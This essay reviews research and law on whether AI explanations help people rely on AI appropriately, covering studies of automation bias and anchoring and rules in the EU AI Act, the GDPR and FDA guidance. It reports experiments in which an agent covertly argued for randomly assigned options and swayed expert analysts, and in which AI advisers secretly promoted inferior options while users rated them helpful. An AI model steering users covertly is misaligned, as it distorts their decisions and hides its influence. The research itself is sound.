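Language models often answer questions that people could look up, which makes their answers easier to verify. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers to general-knowledge questions. Sources, by contrast, helped people tell the two apart, reducing reliance on wrong answers and increasing it on right ones. The researchers add that junk sources or broken links would presumably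 not help.

People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. Language models produce such contradictions because nobody trains them to write only logically consistent text. Polishing explanations may therefore be dangerous. If a bank's software removed every contradiction before the officer saw the explanation, it would be easier to read, but she would lose a warning that something was wrong.

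A good explanation may also discourage people from looking at the evidence. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026), non-experts assessed factual claims and an AI's verdicts on them. Participants could easily open the underlying evidence, and they used it to check the AI regardless of whether it was right or seemed certain. When they also got an explanation in ordinary language, they looked at the evidence less often, but they went back to it if the explanation seemed inadequate or flawed. They also tried to guess how reliable the sources were, although the researchers had removed the sources' names.

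Looking at the evidence less often is sensible if the explanation summarises it accurately, but risky if the explanation is wrong and sounds plausible, because nothing then prompts the reader to check. A loan officer cannot tell from the evidence whether an applicant will repay, but she can check whether the system has its facts right. If the line about missed payments links to the account statement, she can see in a few seconds that a payment listed as missed was only a day late. The bank could test whether officers use such links by putting deliberate errors into practice files and counting how many they catch with and without a written explanation.

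## Do explanations make decisions less biased?

Bias depends on the direction of mistakes, so researchers have to measure it separately from accuracy. If an explanation halves a loan officer's mistakes, but nearly all the remaining ones are refusals or concern applicants from one part of town, her decisions have become more accurate but perhaps also more biased. Researchers also have to test separately for the two kinds of bias, cognitive bias and unfairness between groups.

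### How an explanation can feed a mental shortcut

Automation bias, the habit of going along with a machine, makes the officer search less for evidence against its advice. An understandable explanation can make this worse because it looks like proof that the system has assessed the file properly. An officer who would have opened the bank statements after seeing only the score of 41 may feel no need to after also reading that the applicant has a short credit history.

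Even experts may not always ignore bad advice. The Transmitter describes a study in which 50 professional mammogram readers worked with and without cancer-detection software. The six most skilled readers found fewer of the difficult cancers when they used it, though six people is a very small sample.

Anchoring is the pull of the first piece of information a person receives. People adjust away from it, but not far enough. When researchers can ask for an estimate before and after the advice, they often measure its pull like this:

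weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If the officer first thinks an applicant has an 80% chance of repaying, the system estimates 40%, and she settles on 50%, the weight she gave the advice is (50 − 80) ÷ (40 − 80) = 0.75. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it. A high weight can be sensible if the system predicts repayment much better than she does, but it is a sign of bias if the system's estimate deserved little weight. An explanation can increase the estimate's influence by giving her reasons for it before she has thought of reasons for a different one.

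People are also bad at recognizing their own anchoring. In another experiment that The Transmitter describes, researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The prices influenced the agents, who had seven to nine years of experience on average, as much as they influenced the students. The students admitted this, but the agents largely denied it and pointed to the neighbourhood and the features of the property. Bank officers who are asked whether the score influenced them may therefore give a sincere but mistaken answer.

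Confirmation bias starts from a person's own first impression. *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), which uses a language model to simulate a biased clinician, describes it as attending selectively to supporting evidence, including an AI's recommendation if it fits. Explanations give people plenty of evidence to select from. If a short credit history took 12 points off a score and a steady job added 8, an officer inclined to refuse can remember the first figure, while one inclined to approve can remember the second. Both may end up more certain. Confirmation bias can also cause underreliance, when an officer finds a line in the explanation that seems to justify ignoring good advice.

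All three biases can lead to the same unjustified refusal, so researchers cannot tell them apart by recording only whether officers followed the advice. To test for automation bias, they could tell some officers that the same advice came from a colleague. For anchoring, they could vary whether officers see the score before or after making their own estimate. For confirmation bias, they could check whether officers with opposite first impressions draw opposite conclusions from the same explanation.

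### What happens to "I don't know"

An officer who lacks the information to decide can ask for more documents or pass the file to a colleague. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied whether AI advice makes people less willing to withhold judgement. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian cartoon. Participants could decline any question. The researchers picked details that rarely appear in online text, so the language model they used was almost always wrong.

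Participants in the AI groups could request the model's answer in the first four experiments and saw it automatically in the last one. Some groups also earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. The table shows the share of questions that people declined to answer.

| Experiment | No AI | AI | No AI, money at stake | AI, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 36% | 6% | – | – |
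| Repeat with prepared AI answers | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| With confidence ratings | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| With constant reminders of the payment | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| With automatic advice | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

When no money was at stake, people without AI got 27.5% of the questions right and people with AI got 9.2%. Since the people with AI attempted more questions but got fewer right, some of them must have missed questions they would have got right without it. In the experiment with confidence ratings, average confidence was 75.9 out of 100 for people with AI and 29.6 for people without it.

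This cost people money. Declining to answer cost nothing, so people should have answered only when they thought they were more likely to be right than wrong. In the experiment with confidence ratings, people who had money at stake but no AI got 33% of questions right and 46% wrong and declined 21%, losing an average of 1.3 cents per question. Those who also had AI got 17% right and 81% wrong and declined 2%, losing 6.4 cents per question. Money did make people with AI more careful. Those with money at stake asked for advice on 4.9 questions, compared with 5.4 for those without, and got more answers right. But they still said "I don't know" much less often than people without AI.

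Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this cannot be sensible delegation because the advice was so bad, but the participants did not know it was bad. Somebody whose chatbot is usually right has a reason to accept its answer about a turtle, and no reason to say "I don't know" afterwards. Newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google often answered five of the six questions correctly, so trusting them in the same way would have worked much better. Still, participants were highly confident and abandoned right answers, which suggests that they weighed the advice badly against their own knowledge. We don't know how much this would happen if the advice were mostly correct.

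The model gave brief answers without explanations, so these experiments don't show what effect explanations would have had. A persuasive explanation might have made people even surer, while a note that the model was guessing from the film's plot might have restored some doubt. Researchers who test explanations could easily find out by letting people decline to answer, which most tasks that force a choice between accepting and rejecting advice don't allow.

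### Fifty analysts and a hidden coin flip

The film questions had right answers, but professional decisions often have more than one defensible answer. Researchers can't measure overreliance in such cases, though they can still vary the advice at random and measure how much it changes people's decisions.

Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026), in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, did this with 50 people who work in causal inference, the use of data to estimate what effect something had. The analysts used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to study a fictional farming cooperative that offers its members an advisory programme. They had to estimate how much the programme improved productivity and then recommend whether to extend it to all farms or end it. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the five decisions involved:

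| Decision | One defensible option | The other |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Yield per unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences in their levels | Compare how much each group changed over time |
| Which farms to include | All members | Farms enrolled in the programme |
| How to weight them | By production | Every farm equally |
| What to recommend | End the programme | Extend it |

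For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The analysts did not know this. The agent made the best honest case it could for that option. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the study, adds that the agent's hidden instructions forbade it to falsify data and told it to switch if the data clearly supported the other option.

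On the first four decisions, the analysts chose the agent's side 86% of the time. If the agent had made no difference, the figure would have been about 50%. So an analyst was 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent argued for it than when it argued for the alternative. Analysts who had already taken a side before the agent gave its view were 53 points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed.

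The agent's lean on the last decision, what to recommend, had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. Yet its leans on the first four decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This analysis was exploratory, but the result makes sense because the earlier choices determine the estimate, and the cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of about 3 to 4% before it would go ahead, as IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains. An analyst who had chosen the measure and the method had therefore largely determined her recommendation. A manager who asked her to defend only the recommendation could easily miss where the agent had influenced her.

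Her own account would not have helped much. More than half of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they had to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any of their answers. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, so forgetfulness does not explain this. Some may have found the arguments convincing, in which case these really had become their reasons. Others may have just gone along with the agent. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

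This may not count as bias for a single analyst, since every analyst's choice was defensible and a coin flip adds chance to the result without slanting it. But outside an experiment, nobody flips a coin for each user. If thousands of analysts use the same model and it tends to favor yield per hectare, their studies will all tilt the same way, and their agreement will look like independent confirmation. They also will not know that an equally good case existed for the other option, which is relevant to their choice. This is a problem for the view that honest and understandable output is enough, because the agent's arguments were both, and the analysts were still neither fully informed nor protected from a systematic slant. A defender of that view could answer that honesty required the agent to disclose its lean, but such disclosure goes beyond giving clear and true reasons.

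The effect may not be the same size in ordinary use. *Everything but the Software* (2026), a case study of software development, points out that the researchers deliberately strengthened the agent's preferences and tested one model on one task. An agent with a mild preference might sway fewer people. According to KIberblick, the researchers also registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started.

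Removing the agent would have drawbacks too. Of the 61 analysts the researchers recruited, 11 worked without it. IT之家 reports that 55% of the analyses done without the agent had serious flaws, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the median time was 90 minutes without it and 65 with it. The researchers did not assign these 11 people at random, so the agent may not explain the whole difference. Still, the gap is large enough to make it plausible that the same agent can both prevent serious mistakes and decide judgement calls.

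Expertise may help people catch an agent's errors more than it helps them resist its influence. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals used an agent for a data-science test that a large US company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions, and the experts more often slowed down to check the agent's work. Among the 50 analysts, however, neither research experience nor education reliably reduced the agent's influence. An expert can recognise an invalid method, but there is no error to find when both methods are valid.

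Advisers meant to mislead can shift people's preferences too. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about purchases or personal problems. Some advisers secretly aimed to promote an inferior option. In the financial scenarios, they raised the share of people who preferred an inferior option by up to 38 percentage points, yet between 79% and 87% of participants still called these advisers helpful. A bank could not have distinguished such an adviser from an honest one by surveying its officers' satisfaction.

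### Do explanations expose an unfair system?

An explanation could reduce unfairness by showing the officer that the software counted something irrelevant against an applicant, so that she can overrule it. Jabbour and colleagues tested a medical version of this idea in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). They gave 457 hospital clinicians in the United States written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, and asked how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused it. Some of the AI predictions the clinicians saw came from a normal model, and others came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased, for instance towards diagnosing pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over.

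Half the clinicians saw only the model's predictions. The others also saw the X-ray with highlights on the regions that had influenced the model. With the biased models, the highlights could fall on regions unrelated to the disease, so an attentive clinician could notice that something was wrong. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

| Change in accuracy, in percentage points | Prediction only | Prediction and highlighted X-ray |
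|---|---|---|
| Normal model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased models had lowered accuracy by eleven points, and the explanations recovered about two of them. The margin of error runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so this difference could be due to chance, but a useful effect is also possible. The study does show that clinicians cannot be relied on to spot a biased model from highlighted images. One reason may be that they were not looking for bias, since two thirds of them did not know that AI models could be systematically biased in this way. The study measured accuracy and did not compare results for old and young patients, but a model that errs because of a patient's age will mainly harm patients of that age.

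Highlighted words should be easier to interpret than highlights on an X-ray. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024) had people decide from short biographies, with an AI's help, whether someone was a professor or a teacher. The AI mistook some male teachers for professors and some female professors for teachers, in line with a stereotype. Its explanations highlighted words related to the job for some participants and words related to gender for others.

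The words related to gender made people override recommendations that fitted the stereotype, which made the results fairer, while the words related to the job made people accept stereotyped mistakes. But neither kind of explanation helped people tell right recommendations from wrong ones. Decisions can therefore become fairer without becoming more accurate. For example, suppose the AI labels ten men as professors and four of them are really teachers. If people override half of these labels without knowing which are wrong, they will on average correct two mistakes and introduce three new ones. Fewer male teachers are labelled as professors, but the total number of errors rises from four to five.

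In the doctoral thesis *On the Interplay of Transparency and Fairness in AI-Informed Decision-Making*, which includes this research, Schöffer (2023) also found that people tended to consider a system fairer the more information they received about it. Schöffer warns that a malevolent designer could exploit this to win trust for a bad system. An unfair bank, for example, would have a reason to publish more information if it could choose what to publish.

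### Why a sensitive feature is a poor test

People in the biography experiment seem to have taken the mention of gender as a sign of unfairness and its absence as a sign of fairness, but both inferences can be wrong.

A system can be unfair without using a protected characteristic, because other features can stand in for it. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) compared models that used a protected characteristic with models that used a proxy for one. Explanations helped people detect bias when the model used the protected characteristic, but not when it used the proxy. In both cases, explanations tended to make people agree more with the model's biased predictions. Telling people about the bias and about the link between the proxy and the protected characteristic helped when the model used a proxy. That information comes from statistics about many cases,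 so an explanation of a single output does not contain it.

A system can also use a sensitive feature and be fairer as a result. Suppose 100 loan applicants have short credit histories, and the bank lends only to people with at least a 70% chance of repaying:

| Applicants with a short history | Number | Would repay | Chance of repaying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term residents | 80 | 40 | 50% |
| Recent arrivals from abroad | 20 | 18 | 90% |
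| Everyone | 100 | 58 | 58% |

A system without data on who has recently arrived gives all of them a 58% chance of repaying, and the bank refuses them all. Those refused include 18 newcomers who would have repaid and whose credit histories are short only because their records are in another country. A system that takes recent arrival into account would approve the newcomers. Yet an officer might well suspect discrimination if the explanation lists "recently arrived from abroad", but would probably suspect nothing if it lists only "short credit history".

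The COMPAS system for predicting crime shows how little a list of features reveals about bias. Race is not one of its inputs, but, as Schöffer recounts, ProPublica journalists found in 2016 that black defendants who did not reoffend were more likely than white ones to have been rated high-risk. The supplier replied that a given score meant about the same risk of reoffending for both groups. Each side was using a recognised definition of fairness, and mathematicians have since proved that in general no imperfect system can satisfy all these definitions at once if the groups reoffend at different rates. A judge could read a perfectly faithful explanation of every score without discovering the disparity or learning which definition the supplier had chosen.

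A note that the system wrongly refuses newcomers twice as often as other applicants would help the loan officer more than a list of the features that lowered one newcomer's score.

### Making people think before they see the answer

If explanations tempt people to stop thinking, designers can add steps that make this harder. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this approach, which they call cognitive forcing, in *To Trust or to Think*. Their 199 participants had to replace an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates while keeping the flavour. Some received a simulated AI's recommendation with an ordinary explanation. Others had to make their own choice before seeing the recommendation, wait for it, or click to request it.

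The obstacles reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it the most, and the obstacles mainly helped people who enjoy thinking hard. If a bank let its officers vote on the design of their screens, they would probably reject the feature that best protected them from overreliance.

Deciding first addresses anchoring more obviously than it does the other two obstacles, because the officer has her own estimate before she sees the 41. It could make confirmation bias worse, since she now has a position to defend. The benefit may also wear off quickly in a conversation. The analysts who had already taken a side were still far more likely to switch when the agent argued against them, so having an opinion did not protect them from a good argument for another one, and perhaps it should not have. A first answer is more useful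 as a record, because the officer and her manager can use it to see afterwards what the advice changed.

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) argues that cognitive forcing does not go far enough, because people who receive a recommendation end up reacting to it, whether or not it comes with an explanation or a delay. Miller's alternative, evaluative AI, gives no recommendation. The user considers several possibilities, and the system presents the evidence for and against each one. The exam experiment also gave people arguments for both sides, but they still saw the model's answer and had to judge whether it was right.

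One way to build such a system is to calculate the weight of each piece of evidence:

weight = log₂ (probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose 20% of borrowers who repaid had short credit histories when they applied, compared with 40% of those who defaulted. A short history then has a weight of log₂ (0.2 ÷ 0.4) = −1 for the hypothesis that an applicant will repay. If 60% of those who repaid had a steady job, compared with 30% of those who defaulted, a steady job has a weight of +1. For an applicant with both, the weights cancel out if the two factors are independent among those who repay and among those who default. The officer sees one reason on each side and has to consider what else she knows, such as the applicant's new contract.

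Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested a system of this kind in *Towards the New XAI*. People who used it made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI than people who received recommendations, but they also rejected or missed good advice slightly more often. Missing good advice does more harm when the system is more accurate. If the software is right 90% of the time and the officer 80%, withholding its overall verdict could lead to worse loans, even if it makes her more independent. Evaluative AI seems best suited to decisions like the farming analysis, where a verdict would mostly hide a choice between defensible options. Whoever selects the evidence still influences the decision. The weights also come from past borrowers, so if the bank used to lend only to unusually wealthy newcomers, its figures for newcomers would mislead the officer about the next newcomer who applies.

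### Showing the choices an agent made unasked

An AI agent that carries out a long task makes many decisions that its user never considers. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a teacher who asks an agent for the price of taking 50 children and six adults to an aquarium. She checks the agent's steps against the website and finds no mistake. On arrival she has to pay a surcharge, because the agent had assumed all the children lived in the state. A faithful record of the agent's actions would not have helped her unless she had thought of residency herself.

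Their remedy is to show people some of the analyses that the agent could have run but didn't. They tested it with 48 novice analysts, who stated their belief about a question before and after seeing AI analysis of the data. One group saw a single analysis with an extreme result. Others saw three or nine defensible analyses. People who saw several moved less towards the extreme result and ended up closer to the median of all the results. People who saw one analysis rarely thought of a specific alternative on their own.

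Pipeline Mag's *Showing Users an Agent's Hidden Decisions Costs Effort* (2026) reports a reduction of 0.63 standard deviations in deference to the extreme result, a moderate effect. Reviewing took 138 seconds longer and required more mental effort, although participants also reported slightly more of the kind of effort that helps people learn. Nine analyses had no clear advantage over three, so designers may be able to get most of the benefit by showing users only a few.

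The median is a convenient standard when nobody knows the right answer, but it depends on which analyses are included. In this study, experts had prepared the alternatives. An agent that chose its own could favour one side by picking three analyses with roughly the same result, and the user would feel that she had considered the full range of views. Participants also did not become more uncertain when they saw several results, as the researchers had predicted, even though the disagreement between the results gave them reason to.

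*Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) takes a similar approach while the agent is still working. Its prototype, Sidecar, displays cards listing choices the user's request left open, such as how to calculate how many dishes a party needs. Pipeline Mag reports that 16 people tried it. They spent 13% of the waiting time away from the agent's page instead of 35%, and rated themselves higher on considering alternatives they would not have thought of. Their median rating of mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5. Novelty, which five participants mentioned, may explain some of this, and the experiment could not show which part of the design caused the changes.

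Neither study compared these displays with an agent that asks about the open choices before it starts. Anthropic's researchers suggest a similar approach for judgement calls, in which an agent could ask for the expert's view first or make the best case for each option. *Everything but the Software* proposes that people also write down the alternatives and their own reasons before they accept a recommendation, but did not test this. Any of these steps takes time. For an officer who has two minutes per file, an extra 138 seconds would more than double the time needed, so a bank would have to reserve these steps for loans where a judgement call could change the result, and somebody would have to decide which loans those are.

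## Does the goal justify legal requirements of interpretability?

People who want the law to require interpretability often argue roughly like this:

1. Users should decide in an informed and unbiased way.
2. They cannot do so unless they understand the system's outputs.
3. Therefore, systems must be interpretable.

The conclusion does not follow from the first two steps, even though few people would reject the first and the second is only the claim that nobody can use what they cannot understand.

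One gap in the argument is between understanding a system's outputs and understanding its inner workings. To understand a score of 41, a loan officer has to know what it estimates, which facts it is based on and how often such scores are wrong. The bank can tell her all this even if nobody can interpret the system. Step 3 follows only if people can't understand an output without understanding how the system produced it. That is false in general, since people understand pregnancy test results without knowing any chemistry. It is more plausible for unusual applicants, because the officer wants to know whether the system made a gross mistake, and she can't learn that from an average error rate.

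The other gap is that interpretability may be necessary for good decisions without being sufficient. Even if officers could not decide well without an interpretable system, a law that required one might achieve nothing, because officers also need time to read the explanations, permission to override the score, and some idea of what the explanations leave out. In Xuan and colleagues' experiment, people who worked with fully transparent models still drew conclusions that the explanations did not support. Anyone who defends such a law by this goal therefore has to show, with evidence about officers, that more of them would decide well because of it.

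The argument is stronger if it concludes only that the law should ensure users get whatever they need to understand outputs and rely on them appropriately. This could be a readable model, but also an error rate or a training course. Most actual rules are closer to this conclusion than to step 3.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act reserves its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems. usd's *Digital Omnibus on AI* lists creditworthiness assessments among these systems. A bank cannot avoid the duties by leaving the final decision to a loan officer, because human involvement does not affect whether a system counts as high-risk, according to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems*.

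Article 13 requires the companies that develop such systems or sell them under their own name (providers) to make them transparent enough for the organisations that use them (deployers), such as the bank, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, its accuracy and the circumstances in which it may cause harm. They must add information that helps explain outputs only "where applicable". The bank's supplier could therefore probably supply an opaque model and still comply, as long as it explains in the instructions what a score means and how far to trust it. Despite the word "interpret", this requirement is closer to the view that reliability matters most than to a demand for readable models.

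Article 14 concerns the people who oversee a system. Providers must design the system so that these people can understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and remain aware of automation bias. The last requirement comes closest to the goal of an unbiased decision, at least in the cognitive sense. However, awareness is a weak safeguard. A provider could put a permanent warning about automation bias at the top of the officer's screen, and she could read it every morning and still accept wrong scores.

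These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them a few days before they were due to start in August 2026. They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which include many medical devices. For these products, the European Commission can also limit the duties where other EU law gives equivalent protection.

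Even then, many officers may see no change. If a supplier put a scoring system on the market before the starting date, the Act does not apply to that system until somebody significantly changes its design, and the supplier can keep selling new copies. A bank that buys its system in November 2027 could use it for years without having to meet Articles 13 and 14. For systems intended for public authorities, however, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

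The same amendment weakened Article 4, which already applied and required organisations to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Organisations now have to "take measures to support" this knowledge, but they need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy" in anyone. The European Union justified the change mainly by citing the burden on smaller companies. The bank has to offer its officers something like a course, but it does not have to check what they learned.

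Stanciu (2025), in *Zwischen Innovation und Verantwortung*, describes Article 86 as the only right that the Act gives affected people. If a decision rests on the output of certain high-risk systems and significantly affects someone, that person can ask the deployer what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The refused applicant could learn that the bank used a score, that the score was below 50, and that the officer saw no reason to depart from it. She would not necessarily learn how the system works. Article 86 does not cover systems that count as high-risk only because they are part of a regulated product, so most patients would get nothing from it.

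It is not clear whether anyone can use this right yet. The amendment did not change Article 86, which has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the EU postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk, and the exemption for existing systems is broad enough to cover Article 86 too. A bank could therefore argue that it does not have to explain its decisions before December 2027, and perhaps not even then for systems already in use. A court might reject this argument because the right would have no effect for more than a year after it officially began to apply.

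### A refused phone contract

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied for much longer. It generally lets people contest a significant decision made about them by purely automated means, state their own view and ask for a human to intervene. They can also request "meaningful information about the logic involved", though lawyers disagreed for years about how much this covers.

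The EU's highest court (CJEU) gave an answer in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator refused a woman, identified as CK, a contract for €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found that she could not afford it. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score and said that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". Yet the information she received suggested that her credit standing was very good.

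An expert for the Austrian court thought the company should disclose the data it had used about CK, the mathematical formula, and the value it had assigned to her for each factor. It should also provide a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the calculation.

According to the CJEU, however, the main purpose of the right is to let people give their view of an automated decision and contest it. CK was therefore entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues had proposed for the same purpose, and the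 statement about 4,000 more in yearly income might meet this standard.

An organisation can often produce such an explanation without understanding its own model, because it only has to run the model again with different data. So the ruling doesn't effectively require interpretability, but it does require faithfulness, since an explanation from a second model that imitates the first may describe principles that the organisation never applied. The CJEU also held that complexity does not excuse an organisation from explaining. This part of the ruling gives the most support to people who want interpretable models, and it could become a problem for a bank whose engineers cannot say what principles its system follows.

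The judges had no reason to consider that an applicant may misread the counterfactual as showing which features mattered most, as most of Xuan and colleagues' interviewees did. She may then contest the wrong thing, for example by proving that her income is higher than the bank thought when her debts did more to lower the score.

Organisations sometimes refuse to explain a decision because their method is a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that they must then show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person affected may see. A national law cannot replace this weighing with a general rule that trade secrets come first, as an Austrian law did.

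This ruling concerns purely automated decisions, but it may also cover applicants whose loans are decided by a loan officer. Arthur Cox's *How Much Information Needs to Be Provided to Data Subjects* explains that, in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that a score can itself count as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. An applicant may therefore have a right to an explanation of the score if the bank buys its scores from an agency and its officers nearly always follow them, but may not if the officers treat the score as one consideration among many. A statement in the bank's handbook about human judgement is poor evidence of how much the officers rely on the score.

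EU consumer credit law avoids this difficulty. The current directive covers any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data, whether or not an officer is involved. In the text Lawplayer reproduces, consumers can ask the lender for human intervention, which includes "a clear and comprehensible explanation" of the assessment and of the logic and risks of the processing. The directive applies in full from 20 November 2026 (Huertas, 2024). For the applicant with the score of 41, this is probably the most useful of the European rules, because it applies regardless of when the bank bought its system or how independently the officer judges the application.

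### Software that a doctor can check

American law uses transparency to decide which medical software needs less regulation. In 2016 Congress excluded some software that supports clinical decisions from the definition of a medical device, as *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes. This is the current, nonbinding guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. It dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced a version from three weeks earlier.

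The software must meet four criteria to avoid counting as a device. It must not analyse medical images or signals, so a program that marks suspicious patches on X-rays is a device however well it explains its results. It must work with medical information and support a health professional. It must also be meant to let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations (quoted in Faegre Drinker, 2026), so that the professional does not rely mainly on the software when deciding about a patient.

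According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that the software or its label state the intended use, the patients it is for and the inputs it needs, and explain in plain language how the developer built and validated the algorithm. A developer can provide this information without an interpretable model. A doctor could use it to judge whether the software suits her patient, but it would not always be enough to judge whether a particular recommendation is right. The National Law Review therefore also mentions context about the individual patient.

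In January 2026, the FDA made two changes that bear on automation bias. One concerns software that gives only one recommendation, which used to count as a device on the theory that a doctor should have a list to choose from. The law firm Hooper Lundy reports that the FDA will now not enforce device requirements for such software if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This makes independent review more important, because a doctor given a single recommendation has no alternatives to compare it with.

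The other change is that the FDA now treats urgency as a reason to doubt that a doctor can review a recommendation independently, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The FDA thus recognizes part of the second gap in the usual argument, since a doctor with thirty seconds cannot review a recommendation, however clear the explanation. The guidance does not specify which decisions are too urgent, and it does not cover software for patients.

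Software that fails a criterion is still legal. The FDA regulates it as a device and can demand evidence that it is safe and effective, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes. Developers can thus choose, up to a point, whether doctors or the regulator check the software. This makes sense only if doctors really do check. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, highlighted images did little to protect clinicians from biased models. The experiment tested X-ray software, which could not get the exemption anyway, but the result is a reason to want evidence before assuming that a doctor who can review a recommendation will catch its mistakes.

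### What would satisfy each rule

A transparency rule can require that an organisation disclose information, that readers understand it, or that people's decisions turn out to be sound. The table sorts each rule by the least demanding of these requirements that fits its wording.

| Rule | Who needs the information | What would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | User | Disclosure in a form that the user can interpret |
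| AI Act, Article 14 | User | Understanding, and the power to override |
| AI Act, Article 4 as amended | User | Measures such as training, whatever staff learn |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Affected person | Disclosure of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| GDPR after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | Affected person | Understanding of a true explanation |
| Consumer credit directive | Affected person | Understanding of the assessment |
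| FDA guidance | User | Disclosure of enough information for a review |

Some of these classifications are debatable. Article 13 refers to using the output "appropriately", which one could read as requiring good decisions, and an explanation under Article 86 must be clear and meaningful, so a very confusing one would not comply. But none of the rules requires anyone to show that the information improves users' decisions. The AI Act's separate article on accuracy applies to the system, not to the officer who works with it.

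None of them requires an interpretable model either. Rudin has proposed a rule that would forbid opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable one performs equally well. A milder version would only oblige companies that sell an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable ones are on the same task. These proposals depend much less on the usual argument, because a bank loses little by using an equally good interpretable model, even if its officers never look inside it. The difficulties are deciding who has to pay for the search for such a model and establishing that no accuracy is lost, though the milder version would at least produce evidence about accuracy.

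### How a regulator could test compliance

An inspector can check disclosure by reading documents. Checking understanding is harder because it requires examining the readers, so inspectors may settle for confirming that the screen looks clear. The EU also has few technical standards to rely on. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then, on quality management. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the corresponding duty. Until there is a standard on transparency or oversight, there is no agreed way to show that an officer can interpret a score.

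The inspector could begin testing the loan system without any officers, by taking a sample of files, changing the inputs and running the system again to confirm that 4,000 more in income really brings approval. This would catch false explanations. Dun & Bradstreet would have passed a test of comprehension alone, because CK could have understood the statement that her credit standing was very good.

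Then 200 loan officers from several banks would each review 20 old applications, with the usual two minutes for each. Half of the officers, chosen at random, would see the score and the system's error rates. The other half would also see the explanation. The system's advice would be wrong in ten of the 20 files. The banks could identify wrong advice by running the system on loans they made before they had it, since they know who repaid. They could also insert factual errors, such as a late payment that never happened. The officers should be able to ask for more documents instead of deciding, and the inspector would count how often they do.

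The officers would answer questions only afterwards about what they had seen, because answering them first might lead the officers to be careful.

| What the test measures | Example | Good result |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | By how much did the short credit history lower this score? | "12 points" |
| Out-of-scope inferences | Would a longer credit history alone have led to approval? | "Cannot tell from this explanation" |
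| Discernment | Accept or reject the system's advice on this file | Accepts right advice much more often than wrong advice |

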